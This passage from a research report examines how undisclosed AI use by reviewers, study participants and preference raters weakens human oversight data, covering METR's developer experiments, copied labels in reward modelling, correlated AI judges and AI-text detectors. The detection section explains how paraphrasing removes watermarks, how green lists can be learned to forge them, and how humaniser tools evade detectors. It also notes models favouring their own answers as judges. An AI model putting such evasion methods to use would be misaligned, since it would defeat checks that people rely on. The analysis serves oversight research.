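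The fall in human review for high-volume accounts also depends partly on the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. But these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%, so their low review rate affects more code than it used to.

Comments per line fell under every weighting that the researchers report, but much of the fall comes from code changes getting larger. Their monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Comments per change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1, while comments per line fell by more than half. The line counts include generated files, which reviewers would often skip no matter who submitted them. Even so, fewer comments on a larger change probably mean that each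 line gets less attention. Wang and colleagues similarly report that larger AI-written changes tend to get more superficial review, and that defects introduced by AI last longer when review is shallow.

Neither measure can show whether a reviewer understood the code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits. An independent auditor chooses a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain its design, its behaviour and how they reached their results, without using AI to produce the answers. If they fail, any release that depends on the work stops until they can show that they understand it.

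The auditor needs to examine only a sample of projects. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, a random sample of 17 would have about a 99% chance ($1-0.75^{17}$) of including at least one failure. An audit would also produce verifiably human evidence, because a third party would watch a person give the answers. No laboratory has tried the scheme yet, so it isn't clear how consistently auditors would grade or how easily staff could prepare for the questions.

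### Losing the human control group

A human baseline can become unreliable even if every participant follows the rules. This happened to METR, which compares how long software developers take with and without AI. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The developers described each task they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the newly recruited developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

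METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others were less likely to finish their tasks when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

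Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the remaining seven take 70 hours by hand and 60 with AI, so the measured saving is only 14%. METR likewise thinks its results understate the true speed-up.

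Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first experiment but $50 in the second. It believes developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but it didn't vary the pay within the experiment, so it can't say how much each factor contributed. Participants who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting for one, also had trouble reporting how much time a task had taken.

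METR proposed six ways forward, and three keep a comparison between people with and without AI. More developers should comply if the experiments are shorter and more intensive, possibly with higher pay. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding tasks that suit AI, though the tasks might be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of those who rely on AI might refuse to join, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect.

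The other three are to observe how developers use AI in their ordinary work, to ask them about it, and to test what agents can do alone. METR has since tried some of these methods. According to its *Notes*, METR studied 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code to see whether the transcripts could provide an upper bound on the productivity gain. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more value they created with AI. These methods don't require recruiting people who will work without AI, but someone still has to estimate what would have happened without it. METR's first experiment found that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

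The experiment is good evidence that human baselines are getting harder to collect, but not that mandates are the cause. The participants were working on open-source projects and preferred to use AI. A mandate could make collection even harder, since an employer that requires AI would have to exempt any staff who joined a control group.

Long-term use of AI could also change the baseline that the control group provides. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI to learn a programming library impaired developers' understanding of it and their ability to read and debug code. A developer who has worked with AI for years may therefore do worse without it than a similar developer would have done in 2022. The new baseline would measure that person accurately but wouldn't be comparable with the old one.

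In online studies, the usual problem is undisclosed AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes participants who use a chatbot to write or polish some of their answers, and others who have an AI agent complete the whole study. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this contamination a fundamental threat to research that compares models with people recruited through crowdwork sites.

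Suppose people get 60% of questions right without help and a model gets 90%. If 40% of the participants copy the model's answers, the score recorded as human rises to 72%, and the measured gap between people and the model shrinks from 30 points to 18. Recruiting more participants from the same site would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

### What maintainers add to automatic tests

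Expert verdicts are valuable because automatic tests check only some of what experts care about. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) measured the difference between the two. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its solution. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written solutions for three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). It also included 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

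The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions, so METR used that rate as its standard. A model whose solutions they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the problem.

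The solutions came from agents built between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the rejection rate may be different for current agents. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The result is still good evidence that a solution could pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer.

Human verdicts also contain errors. The maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their projects had accepted, though many of these were close calls. They rated about 85% of the human-written solutions as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Tests can also be too strict if programmers wrote them to check one particular change, as OpenAI notes. When METR ran a small check for this, it found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution on one of 27 problems.

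If the maintainers had asked a chatbot for their verdicts, METR would have compared the tests with another model's opinion, and the study couldn't have shown whether that opinion was good. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models can agree because they share the same biases. It recommends checking a sample of their judgements against those of human experts before using the models in place of people.

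### When AI makes review better

A project whose main aim is to catch bugs may be better off with reviews that are partly or wholly machine-written. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* is an AI system that reviews changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers tested it on known bugs that human reviewers had missed, drawn from 1,000 recent kernel commits, and it found 53.6% of them. Based on limited manual checks, the developers estimate that fewer than 20% of its reports are false alarms.

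They suggest that Sashiko is in some sense already better than human reviewers, but the test can't establish that. It included only bugs that people had missed, so the human score was zero by design. Sashiko might miss many of the bugs that people catch. The test does show how much it could add to human review, because the chance that a bug gets past both is

$$P(\text{person misses})\times P(\text{AI misses}\mid\text{person misses}).$$

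If human reviewers miss 40% of bugs and Sashiko catches 53.6% of those, about 19% get past both. That is a large improvement, but only if people keep reviewing as carefully as before. If they start to approve whatever Sashiko approves, the bugs that get through will be all those Sashiko misses on its own, a share the test didn't measure. The project's history would contain a human approval in either case.

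People and AI reviewers also seem to notice different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 300 open-source projects, found that AI comments concentrated on improving code and finding defects, while people gave broader feedback. Programmers adopted a larger share of suggestions from people than from AI. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, since a programmer may feel more obliged to follow a colleague's advice than a machine's.

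The risk of shared mistakes is greatest when AI both writes and reviews the code. If both models make the same errors about a library, the reviewer may approve the mistakes that the coding model is most likely to make. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb consider this possible but couldn't test it, because GitHub rarely shows which model a product used. They suggest planting known defects in code and comparing reviewers built on the same model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one. Bodkin and colleagues support using AI to review AI, but argue that it can't replace human understanding until somebody proves it adequate.

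### When authorship matters

Who wrote a record matters little if someone can check it against the facts. A team that wants fewer crashes can accept a bug report from anyone if the team can reproduce the bug. The same applies to training a model to find bugs, if each example includes a test that demonstrates the fault.

Researchers who want to measure human ability need to know that a person did the work. They may want to find out how long a task takes without AI, whether reviewers would notice sabotage, or whether engineers understand the system they are responsible for. An AI's answers, however accurate, don't show what people can do. Mistaking them for human answers can also be dangerous, because a company that overestimates its reviewers may rely on them to catch an AI system's mistakes.

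An independent check on a model requires a reviewer who doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. Having a human write the review helps but doesn't guarantee this. A person who reads an agent's explanation before looking at its code may accept a false assumption that an unrelated model might reject. But to find out whether two models share mistakes, researchers need correct answers from another source. When they can't test the work automatically, those answers usually have to come from experts who reach a verdict before seeing either model's answer.

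The number of such verdicts can be small. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies* notes that related fields commonly use 100 comparisons between models and people, though with little justification. A company could pay experts to make that many judgements even if most of its ordinary reviews were machine-written. Proving that the experts worked without AI is harder, and an ordinary signed review isn't enough to prove it.

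## Reward labels from raters who use AI

A preference label contains less evidence of who made it than a code review does. The rater reads two answers and clicks on one, and the click looks the same whether the rater or a chatbot made the choice. Reinforcement learning then turns these clicks into rewards, so a small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the finished model.

### From a click to a reward

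Under the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between two answers' scores matters. If $d=r_1-r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is the logistic function

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Training works backwards from the labels. It looks for the difference that matches how often raters chose answer 1, which is $d=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$.

When raters copy a share $a$ of their labels from a chatbot, the reward model fits the mixture $P=(1-a)p+aq$ of people's preference $p$ and the chatbot's preference $q$. Copying can reverse the majority's preference, and it can also create a reward for something people don't care about. If people choose the longer of two answers half the time, the reward difference $d$ between them should be zero. But if the chatbot picks the longer answer 90% of the time and raters copy 20% of their labels, 58% of the labels favour the longer answer, and the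 reward model scores it 0.32 points higher. Collecting more labels from the same raters makes this estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to zero.

Reinforcement learning can magnify the error. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The best strategy under that penalty multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the first answer's advantage in reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 0.32-point advantage for the long answer multiplies its odds by about 25. A model that originally wrote the long and short answers equally often would then write the long one 96% of the time, although people have no preference. Real training usually stops before this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

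### Agreement without independence

Developers can give the same pair of answers to several raters and keep the majority's choice. This reduces random mistakes as long as the raters make them separately. For example, if one answer in each pair contains a factual error and five independent raters each pick the correct answer 75% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Now suppose two of the five copy their choices from the same chatbot, which is also right 75% of the time. No individual has become less accurate, but the majority has. When the chatbot is right, the majority fails only if all three other raters are wrong. When the chatbot is wrong, all three have to be right to outvote it. The majority is therefore right with probability

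$$0.75\times(1-0.25^3)+0.25\times 0.75^3\approx 0.844.$$

If three raters copy, the chatbot controls the vote, and the other two might as well stay at home.

| Raters who copy the chatbot | Majority is right | Average agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 62.5% |
| Two | 84.4% | 66% |
| Three | 75% | 74% |

Two independent raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 62.5% of the time. Raters who copy the AI always agree with each other, so they raise the average agreement rate. Many teams treat high agreement as a sign of good data, but here agreement rises as the labels get worse.

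A sufficiently accurate chatbot can make up for the lost independence. With two copiers, the majority is as accurate as that of five independent raters if the chatbot is right 84.4% of the time. With three copiers, the chatbot needs to be right 89.6% of the time. Copying may do no harm where there is a correct answer and the chatbot usually gives it. The developer still can't tell how far to trust the vote, because it looks like five independent opinions.

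Raters who use different chatbots are not fully independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. A judgement counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

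independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where equally accurate judges voted independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. On a test that used pairs of chatbot answers, Kohli got a similar figure of 2.0 votes. By the same formula, the five raters in the table are worth 3.6 votes when two copy and 2.3 when three do.

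A second opinion has the same weakness. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of a rater who picks the longer of two answers and two reviewers who approve the label because they also prefer longer answers. Suppose a label has a 60% chance of being right, and a reviewer approves 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. One approval raises the chance to 80%, and a second, independent approval raises it to 91%. If both reviewers consult the same chatbot, the second approval leaves the chance at 80%.

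Yang and colleagues prove that a system which treats such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their system tracks the possibility of shared bias and can pay for a fresh label or an arbitrator when another approval would be uninformative. In their experiments, estimating correctness and bias jointly rather than separately cut the combined cost of errors and checks by a modest 4.65% on average. The system still needs a source of labels that doesn't share the bias.

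Raters' labels can drift towards a model's even when the raters don't copy blindly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotations from community conversations, for instance by a speaker's reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people tagged each quotation. Some groups saw a model's suggested tags, which they could accept or ignore.

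The majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. GPT-4's score against the majority's tags, where 1 means a perfect match, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, even though its own tags hadn't changed. The tag for "basing decisions on data" appeared 19 times instead of four, which would change what a health department learned from the conversations. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident in their answers.

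These were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues think specialists might be harder to sway. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on data for AI in education, cites an experiment in which people labeled less accurately when a model suggested wrong labels. An employer that builds AI suggestions into its rating tool could cause the same shift without any rater breaking a rule.

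### How many raters use AI

The best-known estimate of AI use by crowdworkers is now mainly of historical interest. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site, to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A classifier trained on ChatGPT's summaries and on summaries from a pre-ChatGPT run of the same task attributed between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries to AI, depending on the confidence threshold. Because the sample was so small, the 95% intervals for these two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

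The researchers also logged keystrokes. The classifier marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which supported the result. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the task a month later with 168 workers on Prolific, a site aimed at researchers. The classifier attributed 55% of summaries to AI when the worker had copied text and 9% when the worker had not. Since 53% of workers used copy and paste, about a third of all summaries were probably AI-written.

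More recent evidence shows a very large difference between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied a question and pasted in outside text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. Every Prolific participant denied using AI, including those whose copying and pasting suggested they had used it.

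Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and the Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect fraud. About 41% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. Asking Prolific participants to avoid AI reduced the flagged share from 8% to zero, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers such as a bare "yes".

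A survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, suggests that the problem reaches data used in AI development (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 58 had used crowdwork to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-written answers, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. Most of the 44 removed or labelled these answers, but about 14% kept them without special treatment.

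None of these studies measured AI use in preference labeling. Comparing two long technical answers properly can take longer than writing a paragraph, so raters may be just as tempted to use AI for labels as for writing, though they might use it less because submitting a label takes only a click. AI use also leaves less evidence in labeling, because a rater who consults a chatbot copies the answers out but pastes nothing back.

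AI companies now hire many of their raters as specialist contractors. According to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on people who train AI systems, the data company Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One of them wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria for good answers, then moved to a project rating real conversations. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

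Some contractors use AI despite the rules. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors had been fired for it. Internal rules forbid ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The dismissals do not show how many other contractors use AI without being caught.

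These studies all cover platform workers and contractors, not salaried experts who rate answers for an employer with an AI mandate. A crowdworker paid by the task earns more by finishing quickly, and the client usually doesn't want them to use AI. A salaried expert gains little from finishing early but may need to show that they use AI. Because these incentives differ, the crowdwork percentages are a poor guide to how mandates affect expert labels.

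Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes full-time employees who train AI outside office hours. Such a person could be required to use AI at their day job and forbidden to use it when training AI in the evening. It would be useful to know whether the daytime habit carries over into the training work.

### Scoring labels without knowing the answers

Detectors of machine-written prose don't work on a rater's choice between two buttons. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such data that measures what raters contribute beyond what a chatbot could have supplied, without needing the correct answers.

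The developer first has a chatbot answer the same questions as the raters, then groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, the method calculates how often a rater and a randomly chosen colleague agree on the same question, and how often the rater's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different one. The score is the first rate minus the second.

Suppose that answer 1 is really better in half of the pairs for which the chatbot chose it. Two careful raters who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of these questions, while their answers to different questions match 50% of the time, so each scores the difference, 0.125. A rater who copies the chatbot marks answer 1 every time. This matches a careful rater's answer half the time, whether the questions are the same or different, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers also score zero, because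 their answers always match, even on different questions.

This works perfectly only if the developer's chatbot gives the same answers as the copiers' chatbot. Otherwise, copiers still agree with each other in ways the sorting doesn't remove. Zhang and colleagues proved that their method is safe against nearly any form of cheating if this leftover agreement is close to zero. They tested this assumption with five models and found it usually fails, even when both sets of answers come from the same model.

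A weaker assumption held up better. It requires that, after accounting for the developer's chatbot answers, two people agree with each other more than a copier agrees with a person or with another copier. This was generally true when the developer used the same model as the copiers. The assumption is enough to protect against raters who, on each question, work honestly, copy or guess.

It is not enough against a rater who forms a view and then blends it with the chatbot's answer. The researchers consider such strategies unrealistic for crowdworkers who want to save effort, but blending is probably the normal way to work for an expert under an AI mandate.

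The tests used two collections of real labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other had 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific. Zhang and colleagues replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a model, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer.

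The measure of success is the chance that an honest rater scores higher than a cheater, where 50% is no better than guessing. With GPT-4 as the copied model, the new method reached 91% on the toxicity labels and 85% on the preference labels, compared with 89% and 70% for the best older method. The new method was also steadier. In the worst tenth of trials on preference labels, the older methods fell to 45% or lower, so they tended to rank cheaters above honest raters.

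Ordinary agreement checks can reward raters who copy AI labels. In the preference data before the correction, GPT-4's labels predicted a human rater's labels better than one expert's labels predicted another's, so a company that paid raters for agreeing with their colleagues would have paid the most to those who copied GPT-4.

The method has other weak points. If only a few raters cheat, or if each uses a different model, older methods can do better because the cheaters stand out. If models become much better than people at a task, agreement between honest raters may reflect shared mistakes, which the method would reward. The simulated cheaters also copied models that are now old, and some of the raters treated as honest in the original data may have been cheating. Some real raters scored below the average cheater, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work but not to fire them.

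### Checking and paying raters

Companies often check raters by comparing their labels with an expert's. This check is not very informative in preference work, because careful people disagree. If 60% of people prefer answer 1, two careful people chosen at random agree only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). Someone who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time, so distinguishing a careful rater from a coin-flipper would take thousands of checks.

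Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether raters make the same choice when they see the same pair again. If a careful rater does so 90% of the time, about ten repeated pairs are enough to tell that rater from one who chooses at random. This is a good test for carelessness, which is a real problem. Work they cite found noise in more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets. But a rater who copies a chatbot's answer both times may be more consistent than a careful person, and would then score better on the test.

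They also examine two ways to tie pay to such checks, a fixed bonus for raters who pass a threshold and pay that rises steadily with the measured score. Both work less well than paying for quality directly, because the company checks only $n$ of each rater's labels. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for the bonus and $1/n$ for the rising scale. Checking four times as many labels cuts the shortfall to a bit under half with a bonus and to a quarter with a rising scale, and no other contract improves at a faster rate.

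The mathematics assumes that raters who avoid effort will guess. If they can pass the check by copying a chatbot instead, better incentives will produce more copying. A company could base pay on the score from Zhang and colleagues, but it would have to pay several people to label each pair, and the score doesn't detect blending.

### AI labels on purpose

The strongest counterargument is that AI labels can be useful, and developers use them deliberately. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares two answers, often against written principles, and its choice serves as the label. Anthropic trained models this way in 2022, using AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

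*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) shows how much AI labelling can achieve with human guidance. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources. After people carefully labelled a small set, the researchers trained a reward model and looked for pairs it got wrong. They then found similar unlabelled pairs and had several language models label them, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, they filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

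The best resulting reward model averaged 88.6 points on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger, averaged 73.8. Label quality mattered more than quantity. In a preliminary version, about 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the earlier model.

The researchers tested the steps separately in the first round to see which ones helped. Using language models to filter the data without human examples added only 0.1 points. Showing the models similar human-labelled pairs made their labels more useful, and a version that combined this with human filtering added another 0.9 points.

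Human labels helped most when raters had AI tools. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. When the raters also got machine-written notes on the task and what to look for, the gain was 1.1 points. When they had search engines and AI assistants as well, the gain was 3.2 points. The same raters labelled a different set of pairs under each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets before the raters labelled them differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

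This is good evidence that a rater can use AI without spoiling the label. The project's rules made raters responsible for the final decision and banned them from relying entirely on a language model. Raters had to check facts with a search engine and have code run to see whether it worked. An AI mandate that required this kind of checking might improve labels, but one that only counted queries would give raters no reason to check.

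The benchmarks also test factual and mathematical correctness, where tools are most useful, so the result is weaker evidence for questions of taste, which have no fact to look up. The models that labelled the data are old, and current ones might add more than 0.1 points on their own.

### Models that favour their own answers

More capable models could still be biased judges. Yang and colleagues cite research in which models favoured their own output, longer answers or whichever answer came first. *Modernizing Ground Truth* adds that models overvalue citations and technical formatting. A model may favour its own output because that output is better, so a fair test for bias needs a separate measure of quality.

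Self-preference is especially harmful in preference labels because the pairs often include answers from the model the developer is training. If raters consult a chatbot from the same family, its style has the same effect as length in the earlier example. People may have no preference for that style, but the reward model learns one, and the next model writes more in that style. A later chatbot from the same family may then favour the style even more.

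A developer that uses AI labels on purpose can limit the damage by shuffling the order of the answers, choosing a judge from another model family and comparing the judge's choices with a sample of human labels. A developer whose raters secretly copy AI answers can't choose the judge, and its human sample may be contaminated too. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 looked much better when it was judged against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Deliberate AI feedback therefore reduces how many human labels a developer needs, but makes it more important that those labels are independent.

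### Rewards that need no rater

For some tasks, developers don't need preference labels. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests, and the result becomes the reward. Raters' use of AI doesn't affect these rewards, since nobody rates the outputs. Much of the training that has made models good at mathematics and programming works this way.

Few other kinds of work have such a test. ifeng gives financial analysis and advertising copy as examples, and reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. A model can then mark any number of answers against the criteria. This requires far fewer human judgements than rating every answer, but each judgement has more influence. If a professional has a chatbot write the criteria, anything the chatbot leaves out will go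 unrewarded in every answer marked against them.

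## Detecting machine authorship after the fact

The best commercial detectors recognise plain chatbot prose almost without error, and they rarely flag human prose from before 2022. They do much worse on text written jointly by a person and a machine and on disguised machine text, and code detectors are weaker still. Work from an office with an AI mandate often falls into one of these groups, so detection only partly rebuts the fifth premise, that nobody can cheaply recover authorship later.

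### Three kinds of test

A trained classifier learns from examples labelled human or machine. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero work this way, as does the classifier that Daniotti and colleagues built for Python functions. A classifier can use any regular difference in vocabulary, rhythm or structure, but it is less reliable on text unlike its examples. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open version of Pangram caught 90% of fully machine-written English text across the paper's test sets. The figure fell to 73% without the sets that overlapped with the detector's training data.

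A predictability test needs a language model and a threshold, but no labelled examples. The model calculates the average log-probability of the text's tokens. Machine text tends to score higher than human text because models tend to generate likely tokens. Ji and colleagues explain that some tests also make small changes to the text and recalculate the score, since these changes usually lower the probability of machine text more than that of human text.

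An unusual subject makes text harder to predict, whoever wrote it. The detector Binoculars allows for this by using two language models. It divides how unlikely the text is under the first model by how unlikely the second model's predictions are under the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays about the same.

A watermark is a pattern the developer adds to text as the model generates it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a common scheme. At each step, a secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice, but a checker with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

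If the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, a text of $T$ tokens without the watermark should contain about $\gamma T$ green ones. The test measures how far the actual count $g$ exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With half the vocabulary on the green list, 200 tokens of ordinary text should include about 100 green ones. A count of 140 gives a $z$ of 5.7, and only about one in 100 million ordinary texts would reach it. A short message gives much weaker evidence. The same proportion in 20 tokens is 14 green ones, which ordinary text reaches about 6% of the time. Editing also weakens the evidence. If a person rewrites half of the 200 tokens, the expected count drops to 120, which about one in 350 ordinary texts would reach.

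This kind of watermark caught 99.8% of machine text with a 1% false positive rate in a test against human news articles. But when Sadasivan and colleagues had another model repeatedly paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. They also showed that an outsider can learn the green lists by querying the model many times, then write text by hand that the detector flags as watermarked.

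The larger obstacle is that watermarks won't cover all machine output. Unless the law requires every developer to add a watermark, people can use a model without one, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out. Wang and colleagues point out that watermarks also can't help with the large amount of code that already exists.

### Results on plain text

Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on human passages and on AI passages generated from a prompt of a few words. The 495 human passages predated ChatGPT and came from blogs, fiction and scientific writing by 99 authors. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these as AI, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). No detector missed more than 0.7% of the AI passages.

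Other recent tests had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and caught all the text generated for the study with recent frontier models. With only 200 human texts, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mislabel a lot of human-written pages in a web crawl.

Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared detectors on writing that ranged from novels to restaurant reviews. BFI's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that Pangram's error rates were near zero, while open-source detectors flagged up to 78% of human text as machine-written. Chicago Booth adds that all three commercial detectors in the study lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. Many commit messages and review comments are shorter than that, so detectors are less reliable on some of the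 records that matter most for oversight.

A low false positive rate on a benchmark may not hold on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set the thresholds of the open Pangram model and Binoculars so that each flagged 1% of human benchmark text. With those thresholds, open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, and Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0%. Open Pangram's mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

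The newest commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same period, so the problem lies in the open detectors, not in web text. Pangram 4 also caught 71% of machine text in a test set of languages other than English, compared with 36% for the open model. But its maker charges by the word, which would be expensive for a corpus of trillions of tokens. The open model is slower than a simple keyword filter but affordable. At the speed Visokay and colleagues measured, 100 copies would take about six days to check the 1.6 billion usable pages in a typical crawl.

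### Edited, disguised and mixed text

A mandate is more likely to produce drafts that both staff and AI have worked on than unedited chatbot output. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured how much this affects detection. They took 306 abstracts of academic articles from 2013–2015 and had the model Gemini 3 Flash either polish each abstract or write a new one from the article. They also ran the results through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewrites text to evade detectors.

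| Version of the 2013–2015 abstracts | Pangram flags | GPTZero flags |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after the humaniser | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues see a danger to honest students when detectors flag AI-polished abstracts, since the ideas are still the author's. For anyone collecting human-written training data, those flags are mostly correct, because the model wrote the new sentences. If the polished abstracts are counted as machine-written, GPTZero missed 62% of them.

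Humanisers are the most serious weakness in detection, and some workers have a reason to use them, such as a technical writer whose clients want AI use but no flags from detectors. These workers may not need a special tool, since detection in Epoch AI's test became much worse when the model imitated an author's style from writing samples.

Texts that mix human and AI writing are hard to test because researchers rarely know who wrote which words. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, solved this by having 99 people write in an editor that logged every change. Participants could ask a model to continue or revise their text, though some texts had no AI help. Across the 362 texts, on average, about half the tokens came from AI, and authorship switched between person and machine 23 times per text.

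Dycke and colleagues counted a text as machine-written if AI wrote at least half of its tokens. Of the other texts, GPTZero flagged 11.5% and Pangram 15.5%, while most of the open detectors flagged nearly all. These rates overstate the detectors' errors, because the researchers counted a verdict of "mixed" as a flag, and many of the flagged texts may have been mixed. Sentence-by-sentence detection is closer to what a corpus builder needs, but its false positive rates were 18% for GPTZero and 34% for Pangram.

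Filtering out text with "mixed" verdicts also discards more purely human text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors almost never labeled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" verdicts as well, and accepting less confident ones, raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

### Why code is harder

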